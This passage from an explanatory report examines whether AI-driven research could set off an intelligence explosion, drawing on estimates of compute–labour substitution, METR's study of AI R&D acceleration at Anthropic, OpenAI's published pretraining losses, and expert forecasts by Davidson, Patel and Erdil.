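where *θ* is a constant, *φ* describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more of them, so labour grows in proportion to *A*. If *σ* is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to *A* too, and progress explodes if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. If *σ* is below 1, effort hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires *φ* alone to be greater than 1. In that case a fixed human staff could also have set one off,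 which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* using staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years of data. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using far more of it per employee, computing and employees are probably easy to substitute for each other. The companies did respond this way, and the estimate of *σ* came out at 2.58. If that estimate is right, a shortage of computing power would not stop an explosion.

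Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power in frontier-sized experiments instead of operations, because researchers who want to improve the largest models may need experiments nearly as large. Operations got cheaper over the decade, but the models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This time the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

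The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Some can, as the original transformer experiments did, but others mislead, as Paino said happened with many ideas tested at OpenAI. Better researchers might also get more out of each experiment by choosing and designing it more carefully. If so, estimates based on human researchers would be too low for AI systems doing research.

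Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and almost all the remaining information comes from staff numbers. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices another way.

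Both researchers later worked with a group of economists on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a very different ratio from one to three.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

The economists also tried to calculate how strong the loop is without measuring *σ*. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assumed that 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. On that assumption, a one-point gain is enough to produce another only if it makes AI research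 at least 15% more productive.

The economists roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, based on how much AI companies say their engineers have sped up. That makes *r* about 0.6 in the series that described Yudkowsky's seed AI. The loop then makes each improvement about two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been, but the process doesn't sustain itself. They thought the 9% had been rising and did not rule out that it would soon pass the threshold.

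Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall later. If training a model takes two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Other improvements have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Data could also run short. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

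*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like Yudkowsky's *k*. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless people know its cause.

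### Who sped up Anthropic?

In autumn 2026 METR got unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

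Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model had added AI researchers to Cotra's forecast, used these findings to reassess the case for an explosion in software alone. In the loop he describes, more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI, all with the same computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found the link from capability to labour much stronger than he had expected. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given research effort produces.

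Davidson changed his mind least about whether extra labour helps when computing power is fixed. Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled without faster growth in its training computation, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck view. But this does not test the moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration only at several times the present pace. If *σ* = 0.7, a doubling is still well below the ceiling. Progress might also slow if researchers could no longer train larger models, because some ideas help only at a new scale. Davidson concluded that an explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way".

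Anthropic may also have had more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more of it. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, but only twice as much of each if both grow together. METR had estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's estimate was less than half, after he allowed for extra research computing, though he had to infer how much Anthropic had added. His argument implies that a policy limiting computing for experiments would slow AI research even if AI did all the thinking.

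Nostalgebraist doubted that AI systems doing research were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Nobody credited AI systems with that research, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, and the same method may have been the cause. If so, both jumps came from an idea that people found. The similar size of the jumps supports this, but it doesn't rule out that coding agents also helped Anthropic.

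### OpenAI's record of its losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict. He also released the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's base models, which have been through only pretraining, the main stage of training. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not seen.

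The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

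The slow years account for much of that ratio. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more useful in between, but those gains came from later stages of training and longer reasoning, which this loss does not measure.

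A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much effective compute the fast stretch would take. If the loss starts at 0.91 and falls by 0.156 in a year towards a floor *E*, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.754 - E}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

with the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found. This is about 3.4 if the floor is zero, 22 if it is 0.5, and 94 if it is 0.6. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, and the exponent may be different for it. Only the first figure fits within the usual growth in training computation, which is about fivefold a year for leading models. Better methods, at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues measured, would raise the total to about 14, still short of the second figure. Unless the floor is well below 0.5, the fast stretch therefore took more than the usual progress. But the slow years need explaining too.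 With fivefold growth in computation alone, the loss should have fallen at least three times as fast as it did then, whichever of the three floors is right.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an explanation for both. gw cited reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had saved up, and then trained larger models on computers it already had. This would be a small hardware overhang of the kind the early writers had described, with human researchers supplying the missing ideas. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks any other explanation has to do better. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI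 has caught up, whereas a growing contribution from AI systems doing research should keep it falling fast.

Part of the break could also be measurement error. OpenAI admits that it has little test data, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broad capability indices such as the ECI show no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, so a model's loss may not track its performance when it can reason at length.

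In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in response, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan and Pachocki both wanted companies to agree on when to slow down. One advantage of limiting loss rather than computing power is that a company would also reach the limit sooner by finding better ideas.

### Patel and Erdil

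Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Pachocki made a similar comparison, writing that pretraining could conceivably see such an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027.

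AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that AI can supply original ideas, which McCarthy and Yudkowsky thought were the missing part. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a new AI method may require training a large model. AI could therefore transform mathematics with existing computing power, while AI research might still have to wait for experiments.

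The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Whitfill and Wu report that an earlier study by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found it possible that the returns to research are high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Someone could accept a median of 2040 and still believe that AI can have good ideas. If *σ* is 0.5, a hundred times as many good researchers would only double the pace until somebody built more computers.
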